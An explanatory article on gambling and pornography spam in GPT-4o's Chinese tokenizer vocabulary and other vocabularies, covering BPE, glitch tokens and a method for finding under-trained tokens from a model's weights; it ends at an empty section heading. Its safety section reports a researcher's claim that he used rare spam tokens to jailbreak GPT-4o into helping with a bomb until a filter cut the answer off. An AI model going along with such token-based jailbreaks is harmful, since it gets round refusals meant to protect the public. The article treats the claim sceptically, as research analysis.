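# Spam in tokenizer vocabularies and the safety of language models in languages other than English

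## How web spam becomes part of a model's vocabulary

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a longer phrase. The model can use only the tokens on a fixed list, its vocabulary, which developers compile before they train the model. They usually do this by running an automatic count over a large sample of web text, and the web contains a lot of advertising.

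When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, it also published a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, named o200k_base. The next day Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, extracted the 100 longest Chinese tokens. The longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch", according to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), and nearly all the others also came from pornography or gambling. That whole phrase is a single token, just as "the" is. Later OpenAI models, including GPT-5, use the same vocabulary, according to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

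The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. It replaces each token with a number, the token ID, and turns the model's output numbers back into text. For example, token 56,167 in GPT-4o's vocabulary is 青青草, which literally means "green grass" and is also the name of a piece of pornographic software. For each ID, the model stores an embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest version of GPT-2) that represents the token in all further calculation. Training adjusts the embedding gradually as the token appears in text, so if a token appears very rarely, its embedding holds very little information about how people use it.

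Long tokens let a model represent text with fewer tokens, which reduces computation and lowers the price for users, since providers bill by the token. *Large Language Model Tokenizer Bias* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of Chinese text that takes 12 tokens in GPT-4 and 2 in GPT-4o. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures who looked at GPT-4o's vocabulary, told MIT Technology Review that the cost in some languages fell almost fourfold. It therefore makes sense to give very common phrases their own tokens, but the procedure for finding those phrases cannot distinguish idioms from advertisements.

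### A vocabulary built by hand

That procedure is byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which began as a method of data compression. *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) describes the steps. BPE splits the text into its smallest units and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, adds the token to the vocabulary, replaces the pair with it throughout the text, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches the size chosen in advance.

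A toy corpus is enough to see what this does to spam. Let each capital letter stand for one Chinese character, with no spaces between them. (Real tokenizers mostly start a level lower, from bytes, and a Chinese character takes up three, so the earliest merges only assemble characters.) The corpus has six ordinary sentences, each of which occurs once:

ABCYZ, DABEF, GHABC, EABDH, YZGAB, FCABG

It also has ten spam pages, each carrying the slogan WXYZ. AB and YZ are everyday words, and YZ also appears in the slogan.

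At the start, the pair YZ occurs 12 times, 10 in the slogan and 2 in the sentences. WX and XY occur 10 times each, AB 6 times, BC twice, and every other pair once. Four rounds of merging go as follows.

| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y + Z | 12 | YZ |
| 2 | X + YZ | 10 | XYZ |
| 3 | W + XYZ | 10 | WXYZ |
| 4 | A + B | 6 | AB |

(In round 2, W + X also has a count of 10. The table breaks the tie in favour of the pair further right. The other choice would leave different fragments and the same final slogan.)

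After four rounds the vocabulary holds the 12 original characters and 4 new tokens, one of which is the entire slogan. No ordinary sentence is close to becoming a single token. The word AB occurs six times, followed by C twice, by D, E and G once each, and by nothing once, so its most frequent extension, ABC, has a count of 2. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that no token can be more frequent than its rarest part. In ordinary prose the count drops steeply as a string gets longer, because people rarely say the same thing twice in the same words. The count doesn't drop within the slogan, where WXYZ is exactly as frequent as WX.

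BPE also never deletes a token. It formed XYZ as an intermediate step in round 2, and although XYZ occurs nowhere in the text after round 3, it stays in the vocabulary with its own ID. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores tokens to find such leftovers. The score is F₁ / (F₁ + F₂), where F₁ counts the token's occurrences in the finished text and F₂ counts those of all the longer tokens built from it. In the toy corpus, AB scores 6/6, or 1, YZ scores 2/12, or about 0.17, and XYZ scores 0/10, or 0. A token with a low score is a likely leftover if it also has few different neighbours. The second condition avoids flagging useful prefixes such as "re".

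Most leftovers have nothing to do with spam. Sun and colleagues give "includ" and "tremend" as examples, and *BPE Gets Picky* (2024) gives "entucky", which almost never occurs outside "Kentucky". Sun and colleagues classify 10,337 of the 128,856 Latin-letter tokens in o200k_base as leftovers, about 8%. This is a rough estimate because it depends on their cut-off values and on a public English web corpus used in place of OpenAI's unpublished data.

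The spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary was also built up from shorter fragments. For example, token 185,946 is the five-character Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Three shorter strings from the name are tokens too, and Zhang and colleagues judge that all three come from this name alone. IDs follow the order of merging, so a lower ID roughly means a more frequent string. The name has a lower ID than the polite Chinese word for "hello", which is token 188,633. To reproduce the pattern, the researchers mixed web pages containing the name into the Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, and ran BPE on the result. When these pages made up 0.5% of the mix, the name got ID 181,497, and both the name and its three fragments were close to their real positions. With noticeably more or less spam, they were not.

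This is good evidence that a modest amount of spam is enough. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI's data contained, because a different mixture could produce the same ranking and the team say they cannot check their estimate.

### How the repetition gets onto the web

Spammers need search engines to find them, so they plant the same wording on as many pages as they can, including other people's. MIT Technology Review found a Chinese porn site's name on a Google-indexed search page of the US National Institutes of Health website. The same name occurs in at least five of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues examined a Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual web corpus. Most of the page was ordinary news, but the gambling phrase 大发快三, a single token in GPT-4o, appeared 67 times at its top and bottom. BPE counts every occurrence regardless of which page it is on, so this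 page adds as much to the phrase's count as 67 pages that use it once.

For the same reason, a list of the longest tokens is a poor guide to how much spam the underlying text contained. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) mistakenly concludes that spam made up 90% of the language used to train the model because over 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens were spam. A reader pointed out the error in the comments. In the toy corpus, the slogan supplies 40 of 70 characters. If another thousand varied sentences were added, its share would shrink to almost nothing, but it would still be the longest token if the vocabulary had room for it.

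### Why spaces matter

English-language advertisers repeat themselves just as persistently, but nobody has found "watch free videos online" as a token in o200k_base. This is because a step called pretokenization splits the text into chunks before any counting, and BPE can merge only within a chunk. *Pruned BPE* (2026) describes the usual convention, in which a space starts a new chunk and attaches to the word after it. The English slogan is therefore split into four chunks, which BPE can't merge however often the slogan appears.

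Whitespace is a hard limit on merging in alphabetic scripts, but written Chinese has no spaces between words (*Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025). The splitting rule in OpenAI's published tokenizer code keeps an unbroken run of letters together, with at most one other character in front. It counts Chinese characters as letters, so a run in Chinese can be a whole clause. MIT Technology Review reports that the longest token is 10.5 characters long, and the half is presumably the one leading space that the rule allows. Japanese and Thai also have no spaces between words, so their phrases can be merged in the same way.

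Korean does use spaces, which limit how long a spam token can get. A reader who went through the longest Korean tokens reported on Language Log that dozens were common verbs with formal endings, which add two or three syllables. But a one-word advertisement still fits inside a chunk, and MIT Technology Review mentions a user on X who also found Korean tokens related to pornography and gambling.

Developers can close this gap by treating every Chinese, Japanese or Korean character as a word of its own, as *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Model with Byte-level Subwords* (2021) does, so that no merge can join one character to the next. This is an odd choice for Korean, which already has spaces. Such a tokenizer cannot produce a token for a slogan or for the Chinese word for "hello", so every Chinese text needs at least one token per character. GPT-4o's vocabulary was meant to reduce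 that number of tokens. In a comment in the OpenAI code, a developer concedes about o200k_base that "you can allocate tokens more efficiently across languages".

### When the model sees different text

Slogan tokens cause problems when developers build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A model trained on the toy corpus itself would process WXYZ normally, because WXYZ is the most common token in that corpus and would appear constantly during training.

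A tokenizer and its model are often trained on different data. Sander Land, then an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told MIT Technology Review that tokenizer training usually comes early, while work on the model continues for months, with increasing filtering of its data. If a company removes pornography and gambling from the model's training text but leaves the finished tokenizer unchanged, a spam slogan in the vocabulary keeps its token even though the model almost never sees it in training.

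The first well-known case was in English and did not involve advertising. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) clustered the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They repeatedly found the same few peculiar strings near the centre of the full set of embeddings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token). When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that string, it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to some of the other strings with insults.

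In the comments on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, readers soon traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. A username is English written without spaces, so the tokenizer can merge all of it into a single token. The fragments formed along the way also stay in the vocabulary, where "GoldMagikarp" has ID 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" has 43,453. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, notes that one member, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts on the forum. The tokenizer kept only the first part of that name, and GPT-4 read it as "jndl" or "JDL".

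The commenters suggested that the usernames appeared often in the text used to train the tokenizer, and that a filter later removed comments containing only a number from the text used to train the model. Rumbelow and Watkins had already proposed much the same mismatch as a possible, partial explanation. It has held up well and is now the standard account, though confirming it for any particular name would require OpenAI's records.

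This explanation is less certain for the Chinese spam. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the spam phrases were in GPT-4o's data for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from raw text, and were missing only from the later stages. They point out that GPT-4o tends to answer one spam token with another, an association it is unlikely to have learned without training on text that contained them. In Land's account, the gap begins earlier, in pre-training itself. In both accounts, the model was trained less on these tokens than their place in the vocabulary would suggest, but nobody outside the company can say how much less without the training data.

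### Spam, under-trained and glitch tokens

Writers on this subject often use three terms interchangeably, but it is better to keep them separate. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe glitch tokens as tokens that are nearly or fully absent from training. This description makes a cause, too little training, part of the definition of a symptom.

A spam token spells a phrase typical of gambling, pornography or similar web advertising, such as 天天中彩票, roughly "win the lottery every day". The term describes the token's content, regardless of how any model handles it, so anyone who reads the language can check it against the published vocabulary. An under-trained token is one that rarely or never appeared in a particular model's training data, which outsiders usually have to infer from the model's weights. The standard example, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is not spam. A glitch token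 makes a model behave abnormally, for instance by failing to repeat the token, and only testing the model can reveal this. Rumbelow and Watkins's list of glitch tokens includes " practition", a piece of an ordinary word. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* points out that "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens in the same vocabulary, which leaves little use for the fragment.

Spam tokens and glitch tokens overlap only partly. GPT-4o successfully repeated 54.2% of the Chinese tokens that Zhang and colleagues class as polluted, a wider group that includes some merely strange phrases. Clean examples of glitch tokens that appear often in a model's training data are harder to find. The nearest candidates may be fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty" when Rumbelow and Watkins tested it. That fragment could have appeared many times in the training data, always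 inside the longer word.

### The question about safety

A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request that, in safety training, it was trained to treat as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A low-resource language has little text available for training.

Within days of GPT-4o's release, its spam tokens had a reputation as a safety problem. Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, told MIT Technology Review that he had used them to jailbreak the model. His simplest example was a request for help making a bomb. A separate filter blocked the answers just before they were complete, and he did not publish the tests. Even if his account is accurate, it concerns someone deliberately putting rare tokens into a prompt. Researchers have also found that models can refuse harmful requests less reliably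 outside English, but the two findings together don't show that spam in the vocabulary is the reason.

The evidence does not clearly show that spam tokens weaken safety for people who write in languages other than English. The best-documented spam is in Chinese, which has plenty of text, whereas Das found no such problem among the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens. It is also unclear how spam tokens would weaken safety. Someone who asks a dangerous question in plain Chinese does not normally include a casino slogan, and a token that is absent from the prompt cannot directly affect how the model reads it. Some of the phrases that Zhang and colleagues flag, such as "free video" and "watch online", do occur in everyday writing. The others would have to do harm indirectly, perhaps by taking vocabulary slots from ordinary words, so that the tokenizer cuts normal sentences into smaller pieces.

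## What published vocabularies contain, language by language

OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, so anyone who reads a language can look for spam among the tokens in that language. Researchers have done this thoroughly only for Chinese. For other languages, the evidence consists mostly of lists of the longest tokens and remarks from people who read them.

### The hundred longest Chinese tokens

MIT Technology Review found that only three of the 100 tokens on Tianle Cai's list were common enough for everyday conversation. The magazine's follow-up article, which Language Log quotes, gives "Beijing race car betting" and "China welfare lottery every day" as examples of the spam.

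The exceptions include "People's Republic of China" and "socialism with Chinese characteristics". Officials and state media repeat these phrases word for word, so BPE merges them for the same reason it merges casino slogans. According to the follow-up article, the two phrases suggest that OpenAI's sample contained state media, although Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, joked that such a list is what you get when you try not to train on Chinese state media.

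The spam first appeared in the new vocabulary. Zhengyang Geng told MIT Technology Review that the longest Chinese tokens in the previous vocabulary, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, are ordinary terms such as "life cycles" and "auto-generation". That vocabulary also had fewer than 900 Chinese, Japanese and Korean tokens of any length, so it had much less room for slogans.

The magazine's sources also saw a good deal of spam among the three-character tokens, but they gave no number.

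### Labelling the rest

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, went through the whole set. Six experts with doctorates in fields such as Chinese linguistics, sociology and computer science first agreed on a definition. A polluted Chinese token is one that encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. They divided these tokens into five categories:

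- adult content, including indirect references such as "green grass"
- online gambling, such as "win the lottery every day"
- online games, meaning unofficial services such as private servers for the game Legend
- online video, such as "watch online"
- anomalous phrases, such as "leave something for the master"

Six undergraduates joined the experts for the labelling. The researchers told them to search Google for the exact phrase whenever a token's meaning was unclear, and to label the token as pornography or gambling if at least three of the top five results were. Without this rule, "green grass" would pass as harmless. But the rule also makes a label depend partly on what Google returned in 2025, a year after OpenAI released the vocabulary. The researchers also told the labellers that no label is absolutely correct and that they wanted each person's own understanding. They don't report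 how often the labellers agreed.

They classed 773 of about 1,660 long Chinese tokens (those with more than two Chinese characters) as polluted, or 46.6%. Gambling accounts for 459 tokens (27.7% of the long ones) and adult content for 219 (13.2%). The other three categories, where the judgement is most open to dispute, add only 95.

A different figure also circulates. In the abstract of the preprint, Zhang and colleagues write that more than 40% of the long tokens are pornography or gambling. In the version they published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, the abstract has "more than 23%" in the same sentence. Both versions contain the same table with the 773 tokens. The two percentages come from different counts:

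| Tokens counted | Total | Polluted, all five categories | Pornography or gambling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more characters | about 1,660 | 773 (46.6%) | 678 (41%) |
| Two or more characters | 3,920 | 912 (23.3%) | 799 (20.4%) |

The preprint's 40% fits the upper row. The published 23% fits only the lower row, which covers the labelled tokens that the researchers used to train a detector, and only if all five categories count. The published abstract therefore applies the 23% to the wrong group of tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the change. For tokens of three or more characters, the correct figures are 41% for pornography and gambling and 46.6% for everything they class as polluted.

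The totals are less certain than the number of polluted tokens. A screenshot of the labelling page shows 923 tokens of three or more characters and 2,618 of two characters, which matches neither row. If 923 were the right total, 84% of the long tokens would be polluted. The screenshot may show an earlier version of the list.

Subtracting the upper row from the lower one leaves about 2,260 two-character tokens, of which 139 (6%) are polluted. The steep rise from 6% to 46.6% is expected with BPE.

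The 912 polluted tokens occupy less than half a percent of the 200,000 places in the vocabulary. If OpenAI had given those places to ordinary Chinese words and phrases, the vocabulary would have about 30% more normal Chinese tokens of two or more characters than its current 3,008. The gain for users would be smaller than that, because the most common words already have tokens.

### Nine vocabularies compared

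Vocabularies built for Chinese users are too large to label by hand. The vocabulary of GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has about 28,000 Chinese tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a version of GLM-4 to label tokens. For each token, their program gives the model the list of categories and the titles, text snippets and addresses of the top ten Google results, and the model assigns a category. They trained it on four-fifths of their 3,920 labelled tokens and kept the rest for validation, but they do not report its accuracy.

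They applied the detector to eight kinds of vocabulary besides GPT-4o's, which together with it serve 23 models.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Of these, pornography or gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% | 678 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | 8 |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% | 14 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 6 |
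| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% | 2 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

(BLOOM is a multilingual model from an international research project, and Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba. Llama is Meta's open model and Gemma is Google's.)

The 5.77% for Llama 3 looks high only because its vocabulary has so few long Chinese tokens, about 100. MiniCPM, a small Chinese model, has the same counts and nearly the same flagged phrases, so the two probably share most of their vocabulary.

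Even the low figures for the Chinese companies are probably too high. The published version lists all 17 of DeepSeek's flagged tokens, and none of them is clearly an advertisement. The adult ones include "sex life", "sexual disease" and a word whose first meaning is "yellow". The rest are phrases such as "play game" and broken pieces of text, including most of the Chinese name for Aristotle. DeepSeek's vocabulary has roughly 10,000 long Chinese tokens, so a detector that wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of them would produce all 17.

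GLM-4's list includes "League of Legends", a mainstream game, and a line from recipes, "pour vegetable oil into the wok and heat". The list has 13 anomalous phrases, but the summary table shows only 5. Qwen's list has more real spam, including the gambling phrase 大发快三, which is also a token in GPT-4o, and several phrases that advertise unofficial servers for the game Legend. But it also contains "online game" and the name of iQiYi, a large Chinese video service.

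The comparison is therefore uneven, because people labelled OpenAI's tokens and a detector of unknown accuracy labelled everyone else's. The gap is so wide that this hardly affects the ranking. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about six times as many long Chinese tokens as GPT-4o's and almost no spam, so having room for long Chinese phrases is not enough to explain the spam in GPT-4o's. OpenAI must have built its vocabulary from different text, either because it filtered its Chinese text less or because it had less Chinese text of other kinds.

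### From token IDs to the amount of spam

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam that text contained. A token's ID roughly follows its frequency, so they looked for a formula to estimate the frequency from the ID.

Their starting point is Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. By this rule, the 1,000th most common word in a language occurs about a tenth as often as the 100th. The researchers ran BPE on public collections of text, where they could count every token, and plotted frequency against ID with both axes on a logarithmic scale. On such a plot an inverse proportion becomes a straight line. The real points formed a wide band, so the researchers fitted three lines, one along the lower edge of the band, one through the middle and one along the upper edge. Each line has the form

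F(i) = eᵃ × iᵇ

where i is the token ID, F(i) is the estimated frequency, and a and b are numbers that come out of the fitting. The exponent b is negative. If it were exactly −1, a token with ID 100,000 would be half as frequent as one with ID 50,000.

They placed the lines using quantile regression, which penalises each point by its distance from the line, multiplied by τ if the point is above the line and by 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5, the two multipliers are equal, and about half the points end up on each side. With τ = 0.999, a point above the line is penalised 999 times as much as one equally far below, so the total penalty is smallest when the line is near the top of the band, with only about one point in a thousand above it. Setting τ to 0.01 gives the lower edge in the same way.

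Finally, the researchers convert the frequencies into shares of text. They multiply each token's estimated frequency, taken from the middle line, by its length in bytes (three per Chinese character). They then divide the total for polluted tokens by the total for all Chinese tokens.

They first checked whether a formula from one collection works on another. They mixed Chinese web pages into four public collections, the Pile, C4, Dolma and ROOTS, and tested how often a token's true frequency in one collection fell between the outer lines from another. It did so at least 96% of the time when the target was the Pile, C4 or ROOTS, but only 60% to 69% of the time when the target was Dolma. Because the lines were drawn to enclose about 99% of the points, a high score mainly shows that the collections resemble each other. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its text is more like Dolma or the other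 three.

A stricter test used mC4, the multilingual web corpus. The method estimated that 3.13% of the corpus's Chinese text was polluted, while a count with manual checks gave 2.14%. The estimate was almost 50% too high, but that is still fairly good for a method that uses only the order of a vocabulary. The method was less accurate at dividing the total among the five categories.

Zhang and colleagues give no similar total for GPT-4o, but they estimate that 0.5% of its Chinese data came from pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress, whose name is token 185,946. They calculated from the token's ID that the name makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text, then divided that figure by the name's share of the text on related web pages.

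This figure is much less reliable than the one for mC4. The 0.5% estimate implies that the name makes up about one part in 5,900 of the related pages. If the researchers measured this in bytes, as they did elsewhere, the name appears about once every 29,000 Chinese characters, which is surprisingly rare for pages that are supposed to be about her. If it appeared ten times as often, the estimate would drop to 0.05%.

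Their reproduction of the token's ID, in which they added related pages to the Pile, doesn't settle the matter either. Those pages made up 0.5% of a mostly English mix, whereas the estimate is for 0.5% of the Chinese part of OpenAI's data. These are very different shares of the total data unless nearly all of OpenAI's text was Chinese.

The team's claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the polite Chinese word for "hello" also seems to be a mistake. The two IDs differ by only about 1.4%, so with an exponent near −1 the formula makes the name only about 1.4% more frequent. The researchers cite their formula for shares of text, which multiplies by length. The name is 15 bytes long and the greeting is 6, a ratio of 2.5, so most of the factor of 2.6 probably reflects the name's greater length.

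### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

Even a perfect estimate of this kind would describe the text that OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text it used to train the model. Zhang and colleagues often write as though the two texts were the same. A company may filter the model's training text later, as Sander Land described, or build the tokenizer from a much smaller sample. DeepSeek built its tokenizer from 24 gigabytes of text, a tiny fraction of what is used to train a large model. A company could also add text in some languages to the tokenizer's data to give those languages more tokens, without changing the model's training data.

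Some vocabularies combine tokens from more than one list. Alibaba added common Chinese words to GPT-4's vocabulary for Qwen. Zhipu learned its Chinese tokens separately and merged them with GPT-4's, and Meta added 28,000 tokens to a list of 100,000 from OpenAI's tokenizer library. A token's ID in these vocabularies partly reflects which list it came from, so it is a poor guide to frequency. The many tokens Alibaba took from GPT-4 contain no information about Alibaba's data. The method suits BLOOM better, because its developers built the tokenizer from a subset of ROOTS, the collection they trained the model on.

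Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with that of Jonathan Hayase and colleagues, whose *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses BPE vocabularies to estimate the proportions of different sources in the underlying text. That method does not give the frequency of a particular phrase. It could still help with the estimate about the actress, because converting 0.5% of the Chinese text into a share of the whole requires the Chinese share of OpenAI's tokenizer data. But its estimates also come from the vocabulary, so they too apply only to the tokenizer's data.

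### Korean, Japanese, Thai, Hindi and Bengali

Zhang and colleagues studied only Chinese and say that covering other languages would take a larger panel of experts who know them. They mention a similar problem in Korean, but their only source is the X user whom MIT Technology Review mentioned. The Language Log reader who found mostly verbs among the longest Korean tokens also noticed English words written in Korean letters, such as "site". However, a list of the longest tokens would miss short advertisements.

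Nobody appears to have published a proper count of spam tokens in Korean, Japanese, Thai, Hindi or Bengali. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer*, sorted the tokens of o200k_base by writing system and found 2,346 in Korean script, compared with 7,165 in Chinese characters, 3,947 in Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and 2,095 in Bengali script. The Chinese team labelled its set in just over six hours, so a few native speakers could probably label the Korean tokens in an afternoon.

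*GPT-4o Tokenizer*, by the Hong Kong researcher Henry Luo (under the name HenryHengLUO), lists the 100 longest tokens in each of 11 languages, including Japanese. The MIT Technology Review follow-up, quoted on Language Log, reports that the Japanese tokens include many ways of saying "thank you". A Language Log reader thought they clearly came from 2channel, a Japanese internet forum, but gave no evidence.

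Luo's lists need some caution because he used automatic language detection to sort single tokens, which give a detector very little text to classify. Another reader noticed that the detector had labeled the English word "understandably" as German and that most words on the Italian list weren't Italian. Japanese is particularly difficult because a token made up only of Chinese characters could be Chinese or Japanese. Such a spam phrase might end up on the wrong list, or on none.

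The Thai tokens look more like the Chinese ones, and Thai also has no spaces between words. Yesilyurt found three whole Thai phrases at the top of a list of the longest meaningful tokens in the vocabulary. They mean "Secretariat of the Organization", "today's football analysis" and "open general debate". Yesilyurt, who writes about search marketing, thinks they come from government, news and sports pages. The football phrase could equally come from betting sites, which publish daily match analyses to attract visitors from search engines. The phrase's token ID is 135,127, close to the Bengali word for "Prime Minister" at 134,086, so the two were probably about equally frequent in the tokenizer's data.

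Three phrases are too small a sample to generalize from, and Yesilyurt's list is incomplete. It skips from tokens of 40 bytes to tokens of 26, although the longest entry on Cai's list, at 10.5 characters, should have about 31 bytes. Someone would have to read all the Thai tokens to find out whether gambling phrases are common among them.

The evidence for Hindi and Bengali is more reassuring. Deedy Das, who speaks both, told MIT Technology Review that the longest tokens were words such as "Narendra", "Pakistan", "university" and "international". Yesilyurt lists "Prime Minister" in both languages and "university" in Hindi. Das suspects that most websites in these languages carry news and that spammers mostly ignore them. Both languages put spaces between words, so a slogan of several words could not have become a token, and the tokens therefore do not show whether he is right.

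If spam tokens were the main cause of weak refusals outside English, this difference would lead one to expect Chinese to be among the worst affected languages and Bengali among the least.

### Which current models use these vocabularies

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for GPT-5 and later models. *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, a version of OpenAI's tokenizer library for the programming language Rust, lists it for models up to GPT-5.4. Zhang and colleagues note that the open-weight gpt-oss models use it too, in a variant called o200k_harmony. According to Yesilyurt, this variant splits ordinary text identically and differs only in its control tokens, which mark things like the start of a message or a call to a tool.

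So OpenAI did not remove the spam when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, more than a year after Cai published his list. Each of these models has a token for "win the lottery every day", but they may handle it differently because each model learns its own embeddings. The Rust library's list of models ends at GPT-5.4, so it doesn't show which tokenizer the GPT-6 models use.

The vocabularies of several competitors are also public. *tiktoken 3.7.1*, another independent library, includes those of eight companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu. However, the spam counts cover Qwen only up to version 3 and DeepSeek only for V3 and R1. If either company has changed its vocabulary since, the new one would need its own count.

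Anthropic and Google are not among the eight. Their absence from the library doesn't prove that their vocabularies are secret, but there is no spam count for Claude and only an indirect one for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues describe the vocabulary of Google's open Gemma 1 and 2 models as a subset of Gemini's. Their detector flagged only one long Chinese token in the Gemma vocabulary, the harmless fragment "of game". This suggests that Gemini's vocabulary of that period contained little Chinese spam, unless Google left the spam out when choosing the subset. The result is weak evidence about the current Gemini models.

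It is also unclear whether any company has removed spam from a vocabulary after building it. DeepSeek's vocabulary has almost no spam, but the company could have deleted tokens, filtered the text beforehand, or started with better text. The finished vocabulary would look much the same in each case.

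## Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Two models can share a vocabulary and still differ in how often a given token appeared in their training data. This difference shows up in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which anyone can examine if the developer publishes them. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo describe a way to find under-trained tokens from a model's weights, without its training data.

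### Input and output embeddings

Most language models store two embeddings for each token. The input embedding represents the token in the text the model reads. The model uses the output embedding to calculate how likely the token is to come next. Some models, including Gemma and Cohere's Command R, use the same embedding for both purposes, and researchers call such embeddings "tied".

When a model's input and output embeddings are separate, training text changes an input embedding only if its token occurs in that text. Only weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, changes the embedding of a token that never occurs. If weight decay removes a hundred-thousandth of each number per step, an unused embedding has about 0.7% of its original size after 500,000 steps. If the developers do not apply weight decay to embeddings, an unused one keeps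 its random starting values, which are usually small. Either way, it tends to end up shorter than the embeddings of common tokens. Land and Bartolo's first indicator is this length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared numbers. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has a norm of 5.

Output embeddings need a different indicator because training changes all of them at every step. The model multiplies its internal state by each output embedding to get a score for each possible next token. Training raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers all the others. A token that never occurs in the training data only ever has its score lowered, so training keeps pushing its output embedding away from the model's typical internal state. The output embeddings of all unused tokens therefore move in roughly the same direction, regardless of what text the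 tokens represent.

To find that direction, Land and Bartolo start from tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as numbered placeholders that developers reserve for later. They average the output embeddings of these n reference tokens:

u = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n

They then calculate how far each token's output embedding E points away from u. This is the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (E · u) / (‖E‖ ‖u‖)

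Here E · u is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖E‖ is the norm of E.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two placeholders have the output embeddings (2, 4) and (4, 4). Their mean is (3, 4), which has a norm of 5. A token at (4, 3) also has a norm of 5, and its dot product with the mean is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24, so its distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. It points in almost the same direction as the placeholders, so it may be under-trained. A token at (4, −3) has a dot product of 0 and a distance of 1, so it looks normal. Doubling the first token's embedding to (8, 6) would leave its distance at 0.04, because the distance depends only on direction.

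### Choosing and checking candidates

Before ranking the tokens, Land and Bartolo remove those that an ordinary prompt cannot test, which are tokens that contain only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text. They rank the rest by input norm if the model has separate input and output embeddings, and by cosine distance if the embeddings are tied. Neither indicator has an obvious cut-off, so they take the 2% that rank as most likely to be under-trained and test each one on the model.

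The test uses three prompts that should make the model almost certain to output the token being tested. One describes a device that copies its input and gives a long series of examples, all containing the token. Another shows an assistant that begins each explanation of a phrase by repeating the phrase. The third repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the test confirms the token as under-trained only if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

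This standard is strict, so a token that gets a probability of 5%, where a normal one would get nearly 100%, is not confirmed as under-trained. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some tokens they reject can still cause errors. The test can also wrongly confirm a token, for instance when a model with a strong preference for English translates a foreign word instead of copying it.

"Fishing for Magikarp" tested whether the indicators measure training on OLMo v1.7, an open model with 7 billion parameters and public training data. It compared the indicators with the number of times each token occurred in the first pass through the data. The two correlated strongly across the whole range, from the rarest tokens to the most common.

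They also ran the three prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, which confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2%, or 993 tokens, confirmed 175. The cut-off therefore finds about 92% of the tokens that a full test would confirm, for a fiftieth of the work. About 18% of the candidates fail the test, compared with 0.03% of the remaining tokens. (The paper's summary table gives 178 for OLMo, which matches the count for a variant of the cosine indicator.)

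This strongly supports the method, but the evidence comes from a single model, and the method depends on how a model was trained. The developers of the first OLMo version applied no weight decay to the embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output embeddings. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, two other open models, weight decay affects only the embeddings in use at each step. The embeddings of unused tokens in these models have low norms, but not near zero.

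### What the 2024 survey found

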